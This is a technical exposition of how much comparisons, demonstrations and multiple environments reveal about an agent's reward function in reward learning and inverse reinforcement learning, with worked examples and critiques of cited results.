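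With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, this comes to 15,600 questions, compared with 780 exact probabilities. The bound applies to a list of questions that must work for every possible order. Someone who already knew the order at a step could confirm it with 39 comparisons between neighbours.

A learner that chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers can use far fewer comparisons. It has to sort SA items at each step, and Drago and colleagues use the classical result that this takes on the order of SA log(SA) comparisons. Forty items have 40! possible orders, and in the worst case each answer rules out at most half of those remaining, so the learner needs at least 160 answers for one step and about 3,200 for all twenty steps. Inserting the items one at a time into a sorted list by binary search takes at most 177 answers per step, so the lower bound is nearly tight for sorting.

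Sorting the options at every step is necessary but not always sufficient to rank whole sequences. Suppose there are two steps with two options each, and the judge has said which option is better at each step. The judge must still answer a third question, whether "better, then worse" beats "worse, then better", and the answer depends on which step has the larger gap. The formula for questions fixed in advance gives a minimum of only two. Exact probabilities avoid this problem because they reveal the gaps, which the learner can add up.

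### Leaving out one question

A set of questions is minimal for a given reward function if the answers determine the complete compatible set, but would no longer do so if any question were missing. Drago and colleagues measure the error from leaving out a question by the Hausdorff distance between the true compatible set and the set the learner is left with. This is the greatest distance from a reward function in either set to the closest one in the other, where the distance between two reward functions is their largest difference on any single reward. They prove that for any question left out of a minimal set, there is an environment in which the error equals Rmax, the largest possible value.

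The proof begins with a question that compares trajectories τ and τ′. Because the set of questions is minimal, the other answers do not always settle this comparison, for instance when the two trajectories are neighbours in the true order. When the comparison is unsettled, the learner's set includes some reward functions that rank τ higher and some that rank τ′ higher. One of these gives τ almost no reward and τ′ almost Rmax, and another does the reverse, so the two differ by nearly Rmax.

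This last step compares two chosen reward functions, but the definition uses the distance to the closest one. Suppose there are two options, x and y, with Rmax = 1 and y truly better. If the learner never asks about them, it may consider rewards of 1 for x and 0 for y. The closest compatible rewards are near 0.5 for both, so the Hausdorff distance is 0.5, not 1. This distance cannot exceed 0.5 in any environment with rewards between 0 and 1. Shrinking a compatible reward function towards the constant 0.5 changes no answers, so some compatible functions are always almost equal to that constant, and no reward is more than 0.5 away from it. The theorem should therefore give Rmax/2. This is still the maximum possible error, so the qualitative conclusion still holds.

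This conclusion is not very surprising, because the theorem mostly combines two facts. By definition, the answers to the other questions in a minimal set do not settle the remaining one. And since noiseless answers give no information about the size of a gap, an unsettled comparison between two options allows a large gap in either direction. The theorem does show that the worst-case distance is a very coarse measure of progress. Suppose a learner has compared all but one of the 780 pairs among 40 options, and the two options in the missing pair are neighbours in the order. Only two of the 40! orders remain, but the distance is still 0.5, the same as before the first question.

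Even at a distance of zero, the learner can be wrong about the size of a reward. After every question has been answered, the compatible set for x and y includes rewards of 0 and 0.01 as well as rewards of 0 and 1, so a learner that picks one of these may be wrong about y by 0.99. The theorem concerns whether the learner knows the order, and a mistake in the order need not affect a decision. If the missing comparison is between two poor options, for example, the learner will choose neither. A knockout tournament finds the best of 40 options in only 39 noiseless comparisons. Drago and colleagues want the full order because a reward function that is accurate everywhere is more likely to transfer to a new environment, where the best options may no longer be available.

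### Rewards built from features

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each answer gives an inequality in the weights,

w · (Φ(preferred) − Φ(rejected)) ≥ 0,

where Φ lists the total of each feature for an option or trajectory. Bare choices never reveal scale, so the feasible region is a cone with its tip at zero. With two features and weights of length at most 1, it is a wedge of a disk.

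An answer with a feature difference of (1, 0) leaves half the disk of possible weights, and one with a difference of (0, 1) reduces this to a quarter. The matrix of differences now has rank 2, the maximum. A third answer, with a difference of (1, −1), cannot raise the rank, but it halves the remaining quarter because it implies that the first weight is at least as large as the second.

Noiseless answers can determine the relative sizes of the weights if the learner can adjust the trade-offs in its questions. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) study weights that are nonnegative and add up to one. Their algorithm repeatedly constructs a pair of options whose answer cuts the feasible region roughly in half along one dimension. For m features, it finds the weights to within a distance ε using on the order of m log(√m/ε) questions.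 With five features and ε = 0.01, that is about 27 questions, ignoring constant factors.

A learner that cannot choose which pairs to compare may learn nothing about the weights in a reward function. Ge and colleagues consider data in which one option in every pair is better on all the features. If the weights are nonnegative, the answers are predictable and don't narrow the set of possible weights. Someone who cares only about the first feature would produce the same dataset as someone who cares only about the second, however many pairs they compared.

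### Kinds of feedback and layouts

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly four kinds of feedback narrow the set of reward functions that fit the feedback. A comparison gives one inequality between two trajectories, and a correction gives one between the agent's trajectory and a better one from the same start. They interpret an emergency stop as a preference for staying put over carrying on. A demonstration by an optimal teacher gives many inequalities, because it shows that the chosen action was at least as good as every alternative in each state visited.

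The first experiment used a small grid of white and grey cells, with one weight for each colour. For each kind of feedback, the researchers tested eight sample sizes between 1 and 20 items. They drew 100 random samples of each size and calculated the share of the disk that satisfied all the resulting inequalities. Demonstrations left the smallest region on average at every sample size, and a single demonstration left only a narrow wedge. Comparisons left a wide wedge at first but came close to demonstrations after 15 to 20 items. Corrections and emergency stops levelled off at larger regions because new items kept cutting the disk in similar directions.

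With unlimited feedback, comparisons leave the smallest region of possible reward functions, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. Larian and colleagues prove that comparisons leave a smaller region than each of the others, assuming that the other kind of feedback does not already imply every comparison. Much of the proof follows directly from the fact that the other three are themselves comparisons between particular trajectories. The experiment did not include enough feedback for comparisons to overtake demonstrations. It also counted a whole demonstration and a single comparison as one item each, which favours demonstrations if they take people longer to provide.

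The layout of the environment also matters, because demonstrations reveal less when the available routes have similar features. The researchers sampled 200 two-by-three grids, 40 for each number of grey cells from one to five, and plotted the weights compatible with all optimal demonstrations in each grid. Some layouts left a thin wedge of compatible weights, while others, typically those with more grey cells, left a much larger region.

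The paper's theorem about layouts covers a different case, in which a second environment allows a feature difference outside the span of those in the first. Unlimited feedback in the first environment then leaves some ambiguity that the second can remove. This is the familiar problem of an unresolved direction. With two features, two layouts can both have full rank and still leave wedges of very different widths, so the theorem does not explain all of the variation in the experiment.

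Larian and colleagues designed a teaching algorithm, HSCOT, to exploit differences between layouts. It lists every distinct inequality available in the training environments, picks the environments that add the most new ones, and picks feedback within them in the same way. They used 50 six-by-six grids and 50 grids with lava, held out 10 of each for testing, and repeated the procedure with 10 random seeds. The baseline chose feedback at random with the same budget.

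In the six-by-six grids, rewards learned with HSCOT led to optimal policies in all the held-out environments, for every kind of feedback, while random selection led to worse ones. Results in the lava grids were similar, with near-zero shortfalls for HSCOT. It also used fewer environments on average:

| Feedback | Six-by-six grids, HSCOT | Six-by-six grids, random | Lava grids, HSCOT | Lava grids, random |
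|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

Random selection changed which type of feedback was most useful. In the lava grids, random emergency stops worked better than random comparisons because people stop the agent just before it enters lava, while two random trajectories rarely differ in how much lava they touch.

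HSCOT covered all the available inequalities in every test, but this is not independent evidence of success, because the algorithm runs until it has covered them all. The test performance is more informative because it shows what a teacher can achieve if it already knows the true reward and never makes mistakes. An agent trying to discover an unknown reward could not select feedback this way.

### What mistakes can reveal

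Judges who sometimes choose the worse option can be more informative than judges who never do. Ge and colleagues point out that under the Bradley–Terry model, even a pair with an obvious winner provides information, because how often judges choose the winner depends on the size of the difference in reward. A noiseless judge always prefers A to B, whether A's reward is higher by 0.8 or by 3, while a Bradley–Terry judge prefers A 69% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second.

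This also settles whether to take the gamble. Suppose the judge's temperature is 5. The judge then prefers safety to losing 88% of the time, and prefers winning to safety 86% of the time if winning has a reward of 9, or 90% if it has a reward of 11. So the gamble is worth taking if the judge prefers winning to safety more often than safety to losing. We can conclude this without knowing the temperature or even the exact response model, as long as the same increasing function turns every difference in reward into a probability.

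Most questions about the size of reward differences do depend on the model. Suppose the judge prefers safety to losing 69% of the time and winning to safety 95% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between winning and safety is 3.7 times the gap between safety and losing. Under the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which replaces the logistic curve with a Gaussian one, it is 3.3 times as large. If the chance of winning is 22%, the gamble has the higher expected reward under the Bradley–Terry model, but the safe action does under the Thurstone–Mosteller model.

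Mistakes may also have nothing to do with the size of the gap. If a judge always knows the right answer but presses the wrong button 5% of the time, the better option wins 95% of the time in every comparison, and the frequencies reveal only the order. An analyst who assumed the Bradley–Terry model would infer gaps of 2.9 between A and B and between B and C, and would therefore predict that the judge prefers A to C 99.7% of the time. Comparing A with C directly would expose the error, but without that comparison the wrong model would fit the data perfectly.

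## Demonstrations in one environment and in several

The action frequencies of a soft-optimal demonstrator give equations that the reward function must satisfy, much as the frequencies of a judge's answers do under the Bradley–Terry model.

### One soft-optimal agent

At every step, a soft-optimal agent earns the reward plus λ times the entropy of its action probabilities. The entropy, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), is highest when all actions are equally likely, so λ measures how much the agent values randomness. Let V(s) be the highest expected return from state s, including these bonuses. Taking action a first is then worth

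Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)],

and the best action probabilities are

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/λ).

With two actions this is the Bradley–Terry model with temperature λ, except that the agent compares whole futures instead of single rewards. The denominator equals exp(V(s)/λ), so taking logs gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Substituting the definition of Q,

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

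Suppose an observer knows λ, γ and the transition probabilities, and has watched the agent long enough to know π exactly. The only unknown on the right is the value function V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that the agent's behaviour does not restrict V at all. For any function v of the state, the reward

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

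makes π the soft-optimal policy and v its value function.

*Proof.* With this reward, r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] equals λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Therefore

λ log Σ_a exp([r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)]]/λ) = λ log Σ_a π(a|s) exp(v(s)/λ) = v(s),

because the action probabilities add up to one. This is the equation that defines the value function, and with γ below 1 it has only one solution, so V = v. The action probabilities are then exp([Q(s, a) − v(s)]/λ), which is π(a|s). ∎

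If the values v(s) are treated as |S| extra unknowns, the formula gives |S||A| linear equations in |S||A| + |S| unknowns. The equations are independent because each contains a reward that appears in no other, so |S| dimensions remain free. The theorem also shows that changing the value function from v to v + w changes the reward by w(s) − γE[w(s′)], which is potential shaping with Φ = −w.

With 18 states and 5 actions, demonstrations therefore give 72 independent constraints on the 90 rewards. Exact comparisons between all possible policies also give at most 72, and they leave the same directions in reward space undetermined if every state is reachable. Watching one agent is this informative only because the response model is so specific. If λ is unknown, for example, the scale of the reward is also undetermined.

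A small example shows what shaping can hide. There are two states, action a always leads to state 1, and action b always leads to state 2. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, and suppose the agent chooses between a and b by tossing a fair coin in both states. Two possible explanations are:

| State and action | Reward if v(1) = 0 and v(2) = 0 | Reward if v(1) = 0 and v(2) = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, a | −0.69 | −0.69 |
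| 1, b | −0.69 | −1.69 |
| 2, a | −0.69 | 1.31 |
| 2, b | −0.69 | 0.31 |

In the first explanation, the agent is indifferent to everything. In the second, it receives 2 more reward per step in state 2 than in state 1, but choosing b reduces its reward by 1, which exactly cancels the discounted benefit of being in state 2 at the next step. Observing more coin tosses cannot distinguish the two explanations.

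Econometricians had essentially this result two decades earlier. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits it to Magnac and Thesmar, who published it in 2002 for dynamic discrete choice models. In those models the agent always takes the best action, but a private random shock changes the payoff of each action at each step. Kang proves that if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and unit scale, the action probabilities are the same as those of a soft-optimal agent with λ = 1. An observer therefore can't distinguish an agent that likes randomness from one that always takes the best action but has hidden, changing tastes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the result to infinite sets of states and actions, where rewards for state–action pairs that the agent never visits are also undetermined.

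### One fully optimal agent

As λ shrinks to zero, the agent becomes fully optimal and typically takes the same action every time it visits a state, so its action frequencies are no longer informative. The observer learns only that the chosen action in each state is at least as good as each alternative, which gives |S|(|A| − 1) inequalities.

Cao and colleagues point out that this excludes little. A constant reward fits any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal. Any behaviour also fits a reward that is positive for the observed action in each state and zero for every other action. In the two-state environment, an agent that always chooses b might like the action itself or being in state 2. Like bare comparisons, the inequalities do not determine the reward's scale. If the chosen action is strictly better than the alternatives, the set of rewards that satisfy the inequalities has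 as many dimensions as the set of all rewards.

### A fixed deadline

The count for a soft-optimal agent can change if the agent has a fixed number of steps, H. If the reward may differ from step to step, little is gained. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the formula for this case:

rₜ(s, a) = λ log πₜ(a|s) + vₜ(s) − γE[vₜ₊₁(s′)],

where the value after the last step is zero. The observer can choose a separate function vₜ for every step, so H|S| dimensions stay free.

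If the reward is the same at every step, one reward function must fit a policy that changes as the deadline approaches. The agent considers only the immediate reward at the last step but also considers future rewards at earlier steps, so comparing its policy across steps helps to separate the immediate reward from the value of future rewards.

If the agent in the example has two steps and is indifferent, it chooses b half the time at each step. Under the second explanation, it still chooses b half the time at the first step, because the penalty of 1 cancels the discounted future benefit of 1. At the last step there is only the penalty, so the log odds of b are −1 and the agent chooses b 27% of the time. In this case, demonstrations from one agent in one environment are enough to determine the reward up to a constant.

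Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, turn this idea into a rank test. Each state, action and time step gives one equation,

r(s, a) + γE[Vₜ₊₁(s′)] − Vₜ(s) = λ log πₜ(a|s),

with the same r throughout. The test keeps the equations for states that the agent can reach at the time in question, computes the null space, and looks at its reward part. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when that part has one dimension. The equations also provide a check on the model, because many changing policies have no solution with a fixed reward.

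A 5-by-5 grid with 4 actions and 15 steps gives at most 1,500 equations in 100 unknown rewards and 375 unknown values, which a computer can handle easily. Cao and colleagues had already given a condition for this setting, which is that the vectors of discounted expected time spent in each state under different action sequences must include |S| linearly independent ones. Checking this directly would require going through 4¹⁵ sequences, or about a billion.

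Shehab and colleagues tried three versions of this grid. Each action moved the agent in the intended direction with probability 0.9, and otherwise it moved to a random neighbouring cell or stayed put. In the open grid, the reward was determined up to a constant from any starting cell. In the second grid, the agent started in a strip of cells that it could leave but not re-enter. In the third, a wall forced an agent starting in the bottom left corner to travel up the left-hand column. The reward was not determined up to a constant in the second and third grids, and the remaining ambiguity was in the rewards of the cells in the strip and the walled column. This makes sense for the column, because the agent passes through each of its cells at a fixed time whatever it does, so a bonus there can't affect its choices.

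The open grid also failed if the agent could never stay in the same cell. Cao and colleagues' result on environments where the agent moves through groups of states in a fixed cycle explains why. If we colour the cells like a chessboard, every move takes the agent to a cell of the other colour. From a known starting cell, it is therefore on black cells at the same times whatever it does. Adding a constant to the rewards of all black cells then changes every return by the same amount. If the agent can stay put, the times it is on black cells depend on its actions.

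### Two agents with the same reward

Observing a second agent can help identify the reward even without a deadline. In the two-state example, suppose another agent has the same reward but a discount factor of 0.9. If the reward is constant, this agent also chooses b half the time. Under the other explanation, choosing b still lowers the immediate reward by 1, but being in state 2 at the next step is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The log odds of b are then 1.8 − 1 = 0.8, so the agent chooses it 69% of the time.

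Cao and colleagues proved that two agents are enough to determine the reward up to a constant if their environments or discount factors differ sufficiently. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a version of the condition that is easier to check. Both agents' behaviour must give the same reward, so for every state and action

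λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)],

where E₁ and E₂ are expectations under the two agents' transition probabilities. Moving the unknowns to one side gives

v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] − v₂(s) + γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) − λ log π₁(a|s).

This is a linear system of |S||A| equations in 2|S| unknowns, and the unknown reward no longer appears in it.

The rank is at most 2|S| − 1, because adding 1/(1 − γ₁) to every value of v₁ and 1/(1 − γ₂) to every value of v₂ leaves all the equations satisfied. This change amounts to adding 1 to every reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that the two agents determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank reaches this maximum.

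*Proof.* If the rank is 2|S| − 1, the direction just described is the only unresolved one. The data then determine v₁ up to a constant, and the single-agent formula determines the reward up to a constant. If the rank is lower, the null space contains another pair of functions, w₁ and w₂. They cannot both be constant, because the only constant pairs that satisfy the equations are multiples of the first. If w₁ were constant, the equations would make w₂ constant too, so w₁ must vary. Adding w₁(s) − γ₁E₁[w₁(s′)] to the reward then leaves both agents' behaviour unchanged, and this change is not a constant, since it could be constant only if w₁ were. ∎

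Each agent alone leaves |S| dimensions of shaping free. Together they leave only the changes that count as shaping in both environments, which form a space of dimension 2|S| minus the rank. With two or more actions there are always enough equations to reach the maximum rank, so again only the number of independent equations matters. For K agents, the required rank is K|S| − 1.

Rolland and colleagues tested the condition on random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was 35, the maximum, in all 100 runs. We should expect this with random transition probabilities. The rank is below the maximum only if certain polynomials in those probabilities are all zero, so if one environment of a given size reaches the maximum, almost every random one does. The runs therefore don't show how often structured environments satisfy the condition.

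The researchers also used a grid of 100 cells with four actions, in which the agent moved to a random neighbouring cell with probability 0.2 in one environment and 0.4 in the other. Although both environments had a discount factor of 0.9, the difference in noise was enough to recover the true reward up to a constant. They also derived a version of the condition for estimated transition probabilities.

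### Different discount factors only

If two agents act in the same environment with different discount factors, the condition becomes simpler. For a pair w₁, w₂ in the null space,

w₁(s) − w₂(s) = E[γ₁w₁(s′) − γ₂w₂(s′)].

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the right side can't either. If constants are the only functions of the state whose expected next value is the same for every action, then γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂ is some constant c, and the equation makes w₁ − w₂ equal to c as well. Because the discount factors differ, both w₁ and w₂ must be constant, so the agents determine the reward up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues show that this requirement is also necessary. It is met when the differences between one action's transition matrix and each of the others, stacked into a single matrix, have rank |S| − 1, as they did for the 100-cell grid.

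The same condition applies to a single agent when we know that its reward depends on the state but not on the action. Two such rewards can explain the same policy only if they differ by some w(s) − γE[w(s′)] that doesn't depend on the action, which again requires the expected next value of w to be the same for every action. So one agent determines such a reward, if one exists, under exactly the condition that lets two discount factors determine an arbitrary reward. In the two-state example, someone who assumed that the reward didn't depend on the action would conclude from the first agent's coin tosses that it was indifferent between the states.

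All of this assumes that the observer knows the discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) shows that if the assumed values are wrong, the set of compatible rewards may not contain the true one. Suppose the true reward in the example gives b a penalty of 1 and makes state 2 worth 2 more than state 1, but the observer believes the second agent's discount factor is 0.7 instead of 0.9. The equations still have a solution that reproduces both agents' behaviour perfectly, but it doubles the true differences, giving b a penalty of 2 and making state 2 worth 4 more than state 1.

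### Variables that no action can affect

In some environments, demonstrations from any number of agents do not determine a unique reward function. Rolland and colleagues call a state variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its current value, not on the action or the rest of the state. The weather is usually exogenous for a driver, as is the stock market for a small investor.

A bonus that depends only on such a variable can't influence behaviour. An agent that earns 5 extra points on rainy days can't make it rain, so it acts as it would without the points. To see the effect on the equations, add any function g(e) of the exogenous variable e to the reward. For each agent i there is a function wᵢ with

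wᵢ(e) − γᵢEᵢ[wᵢ(e′)] = g(e),

because this is a system with one equation and one unknown for each value of e, and with γᵢ below 1 it always has a unique solution. The bonus is therefore potential shaping for every agent, even if the weather follows different probabilities in each agent's environment. If e can take m values, at least m dimensions stay free, one of which is the ordinary constant.

Rolland and colleagues demonstrated this by adding wind to the grid, with a new direction drawn at random at each step. Adding agents, each with a different distribution of wind directions, reduced the number of free dimensions until there were four agents. Further agents made no difference. The researchers conjecture that this limit is connected to the number of possible wind directions. There are four directions, since the 100 cells give 400 states. The limit probably arises because any distribution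 over four directions is a linear combination of four suitably different ones, so a fifth agent's environment adds no new information.

### An investment model

The most detailed example in the paper by Rolland and colleagues is a standard economic model of a firm. The state consists of the firm's capital k and its productivity z. The firm chooses a rate of investment a, and its capital in the next period is

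k′ = (1 − δ)k + ak,

where δ is the rate of depreciation. Productivity follows random shocks that the firm can't affect, so it is exogenous. The computer version has 20 levels of capital, 20 levels of productivity and 20 rates of investment, which makes 400 states and 8,000 unknown rewards. The researchers compared two environments in which the shocks had standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04.

| Assumed form of the reward | Unknowns in the system | Rank needed | Rank found |
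|---|---|---|---|
| Any function of state and action | 800 values | 799 | 552 |
| Weighted sum of three known features | 800 values and 3 weights | 803 | 803 |

Without further assumptions, 800 − 552 = 248 dimensions stay free. Productivity, the exogenous variable, accounts for only 20 of them, one for each of its levels. Capital accounts for another 20, because it responds to investment in the same way in both environments, so a potential that depends only on capital changes the reward identically in both. Both groups include the constant potentials, which form one dimension, so together they account for 39 of the 248.

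The rest probably reflects how similar the two environments are. Let ρ be the rank of the difference between their 20-by-20 matrices of productivity transitions. If the firm can move between any two levels of capital and both firms have the same discount factor, solving the system leaves 20(20 − ρ) + ρ dimensions free, which is 248 when ρ is 8. The largest possible ρ is 19, which would leave only the 39 dimensions already explained. A better choice of shocks could therefore remove most of the ambiguity. Even so, the paper reports that the 552 constraints were enough to predict the firm's behaviour in a third environment with much larger shocks.

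The second row of the table adds the requirement that the reward be a weighted sum of three features: the firm's output, its capital after depreciation and its investment. The true weights are 1, 1 and −1. The enlarged system has full rank, 803, so the data determine the weights exactly. The requirement also rules out adding a constant to the reward, because no weighted sum of the three features has the same nonzero value for every state and action.

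This result seems to depend on the rounding of capital to 20 levels. Take capital itself as the value function in the shaping formula. The change to the reward is then

k − γk′ = k − γ(1 − δ)k − γak,

which is a weighted sum of the second and third features. With 10% depreciation and a discount factor of 0.9, weights of 1, 1.21 and −1.9 would produce the same behaviour as the true weights. Both environments have this ambiguity if the firms share the same depreciation rate and discount factor, so in the model with continuous capital the rank would fall short by at least one. Rounding to a grid, or cutting off investments that would take the firm beyond its edge, breaks the exact relation between k and k′ and can supply the missing constraint. The three features still remove nearly all of the 248 free dimensions, but an economist should not rely on the last one.

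### Environments chosen by the learner

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the learner design the environments instead of taking them as given. They assume that the reward depends only on the state and that the agent is fully optimal, so its behavior in each environment yields only inequalities that the reward must satisfy. No experiment can reveal the scale of the reward or an additive constant, and the learner has to assume that the agent is not simply indifferent.

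If the learner can choose any transition probabilities, it can find the rest of the reward to any desired precision in two stages.

The first stage finds the best and worst states by a knockout tournament. The learner pairs up the states and, within each pair, lets the agent stay where it is or move to the other state. The agent's policy shows which state of each pair it prefers. A single environment can test all the pairs at once, so each environment halves the number of candidates.

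In the second stage, the agent chooses in each remaining state between staying there forever and taking a gamble that moves it permanently to the worst state with probability α or to the best state with probability 1 − α. Its choice shows whether the state's reward is above or below the gamble's expected reward. The learner then adjusts α by binary search, as with the gambles offered to a noiseless judge, but for all these states at once.

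If rewards are scaled so that the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1, the number of environments needed for d states and a precision of ε is on the order of log(d/ε). With 1,000 states and ε = 0.01, it takes about 10 environments to find the best state, 10 to find the worst and 7 for the gambles. Two soft-optimal agents can also determine a reward function over that many states, but the observer must know their action probabilities exactly, whereas here the observer only needs to know which action the agent prefers in each state.

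Amin and Singh also consider a learner that must choose from a limited set of environments, because experimenters can rarely create any environment they like. Few could make an animal jump from one corner of a maze to another, for example. Their greedy algorithm picks the environment that is guaranteed to remove the largest volume of compatible rewards, whatever the agent does. Any given experiment removes less volume if the learner has already carried out others, which leads to a performance guarantee. If V is an upper bound on the initial volume, the greedy algorithm needs at most n ln(V/ε) experiments to come within ε of the volume that the best strategy can be sure of removing with n experiments.

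The tests used 10-by-10 mazes with one cell worth 10, five cells worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. The experimenter could add or remove walls. The baseline used a standard method to infer the rewards from one maze at a time, across 100 random mazes and several settings. Even with the best combination of maze and settings, the error in the worst cell averaged more than 5, half the value of the most valuable cell. One difficulty is that a cell with a small reward may lie on the shortest path to the large one, so the agent passes through it whether or not it has any value. Moving the walls can force the agent to choose between the two cells.

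An environment can also be redundant. Larian and colleagues give an example with two grids, where demonstrations in the second add no information about the reward function to those in the first.

### The recovery matrix

If a fully optimal agent's controls vary continuously, like the forces on the joints of a robot arm, its behavior can provide equations that the reward must satisfy. At an optimum, a slight change to any control has no first-order effect on the total cost (the negative of the total reward), since otherwise a small adjustment in one direction would reduce the cost. Inferring the cost from these conditions is called inverse optimal control.

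Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations*, use these conditions to infer a cost from part of a trajectory. The cost is a weighted sum of q features with unknown weights. The system's state has n coordinates, and n further unknowns, called costates, represent the part of the trajectory after the observations end. They measure how the future cost would respond to a small change in each coordinate. The optimality conditions then take the form

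H × (weights and costates) = 0,

where H is the recovery matrix. It has q + n columns, and each observed time step contributes one row for each control.

The true weights and costates solve this equation, and so does any multiple of them. If the features are adequate, the matrix's rank therefore can't exceed q + n − 1. Once it reaches that number, the observations determine the weights up to scale. Jin and colleagues prove that another observation never lowers the rank, provided that any small change in the current state changes the next state. The rank therefore tends to grow as observations arrive, and a program can update the matrix at each step and stop observing when the rank reaches q + n − 1.

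With m controls, this takes at least (q + n − 1)/m time steps. In one simulation with two coordinates, one control and three features, the minimum was four steps, and the method settled on the right weights after about 20 steps, wherever in the trajectory it started. Earlier methods, which did not account for the trajectory beyond the observed segment, needed 25 steps when observation began at the first step and 60 when it began at the third. When it began at the sixth step or later, they gave wrong weights until the observations reached the end of the trajectory.

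The final rank also helps to identify a poor choice of features. If it reaches q + n, the only solution is zero, so no weighted sum of the features explains the trajectory and the feature set is incomplete. If two different weighted sums explain the trajectory equally well, the rank stays below q + n − 1 however long the observation lasts. Adding features makes an incomplete set less likely, but makes it more likely that different weighted sums will fit equally well.

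## Limited data and nearly dependent constraints

A full-rank constraint matrix determines the rewards if the data are exact. In practice, log odds and transition probabilities are estimates, and when constraints are nearly dependent, small errors in the estimates can cause large errors in the rewards.

Suppose a reward has two unknown weights that satisfy

w₁ + w₂ = 2
w₁ + 1.01w₂ = 2.01

The rank is 2, and the only solution is w₁ = w₂ = 1. If the last number is 2.03 instead of 2.01, the solution becomes w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 3. An error of 0.02 in the data moves each weight by 2 and changes the sign of w₁.

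The smallest singular value of A, written σ, is the shortest length that Av can have when v has length 1. It is zero if there is an unresolved direction. If it is positive but tiny, the rewards can move a long way in some direction while the predicted data hardly change. For a least-squares estimate r̂,

‖r̂ − r‖ ≤ ‖error in y‖ / σ.

In the example σ is about 0.005, so errors in the data can grow up to 200-fold.

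### Estimated transition matrices

The rank test for two soft-optimal agents assumes exact transition matrices. Rolland and colleagues warn that it can mislead when the matrices are estimated, because tiny errors can change the rank. Sampling errors break exact dependences, so the computed rank will usually be too high. In the windy grid, for example, finite data would make the wind seem to depend slightly on the agent's actions. The computed rank could then reach its maximum, even though observing any number of agents would not determine the reward.

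They prove that the true matrix has the required rank if

σ > ε√(2|A|) max(γ₁, γ₂).

Here σ is the second-smallest singular value of the matrix built from the estimates, |A| is the number of actions, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the two agents' discount factors. The number ε is an upper bound on the error in every estimated transition matrix, where the error is the most that the difference between the true and estimated matrices can stretch a vector of length 1. The smallest singular value is always zero because of the additive constant, so the test uses the next one. (The theorem calls σ an eigenvalue, but the matrix is usually not square, and the proof uses singular values.)

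The proof uses Weyl's inequality, which implies that adding an error matrix E to a matrix changes each singular value by at most the norm of E. Here E has one block for each agent and action. Each block has norm at most ε max(γ₁, γ₂), so the norm of E is at most √(2|A|) ε max(γ₁, γ₂). If σ is larger than this bound, the true second-smallest singular value can't be zero.

With four actions and discount factors of 0.9, σ must exceed about 2.5ε to confirm that the true rank is high enough. If σ is smaller, the true rank may or may not be high enough.

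Rolland and colleagues also bound ε in terms of N, the number of observed transitions for each action. For large N, the bound falls as 1/√N. For a grid of 100 cells, guaranteeing an ε of 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 450 million transitions per action. This is a worst case, and the actual error would be much smaller because each move in a grid has only a few possible outcomes.

### Estimated log odds

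For comparisons, the errors come from the limited number of answers. If m judges compare two items and each prefers the first with probability p, the observed share p̂ has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m). The slope of log(p/(1 − p)) is 1/(p(1 − p)), so the standard error of the estimated log odds is approximately

√(p(1 − p)/m) × 1/(p(1 − p)) = 1/√(m p(1 − p)).

| Preference probability | Difference in reward | Standard error with 100 answers | Answers needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
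|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.20 | 400 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 0.23 | 533 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.33 | 1,111 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 1.01 | 10,101 |

The approximation understates the error in the last row. With p = 0.99, all 100 answers agree 37% of the time, which makes the estimated log odds infinite.

### Ten items in a chain or in all pairs

The electrical analogy for comparison graphs also works for errors. If each wire's resistance is the variance of that pair's log odds, 1/(m p(1 − p)), then the effective resistance between two items approximately equals the variance of the estimated difference between their rewards. Effective resistance is the resistance of a single wire that could replace the whole network between the two items. Variances add along a path, like resistances in series, and extra paths reduce the variance, like wires added in parallel.

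Suppose judges give 900 answers about ten items and every preference probability is near one half, so a pair with m answers has a resistance of 4/m. In a chain, judges compare each item only with the next. There are nine links with 100 answers each, so the variance of the estimated difference between the two ends is 9 × 0.04 = 0.36.

If judges compare all 45 pairs, each pair gets 20 answers and a resistance of 0.2. Any two items have one direct wire between them and eight two-step paths with a resistance of 0.4 each. The combined resistance is 1/(1/0.2 + 8/0.4) = 0.04, one ninth of the resistance between the ends of the chain. Neighbours in the chain, which judges compare directly 100 times, also have a variance of 0.04, so the chain isn't more accurate for any pair.

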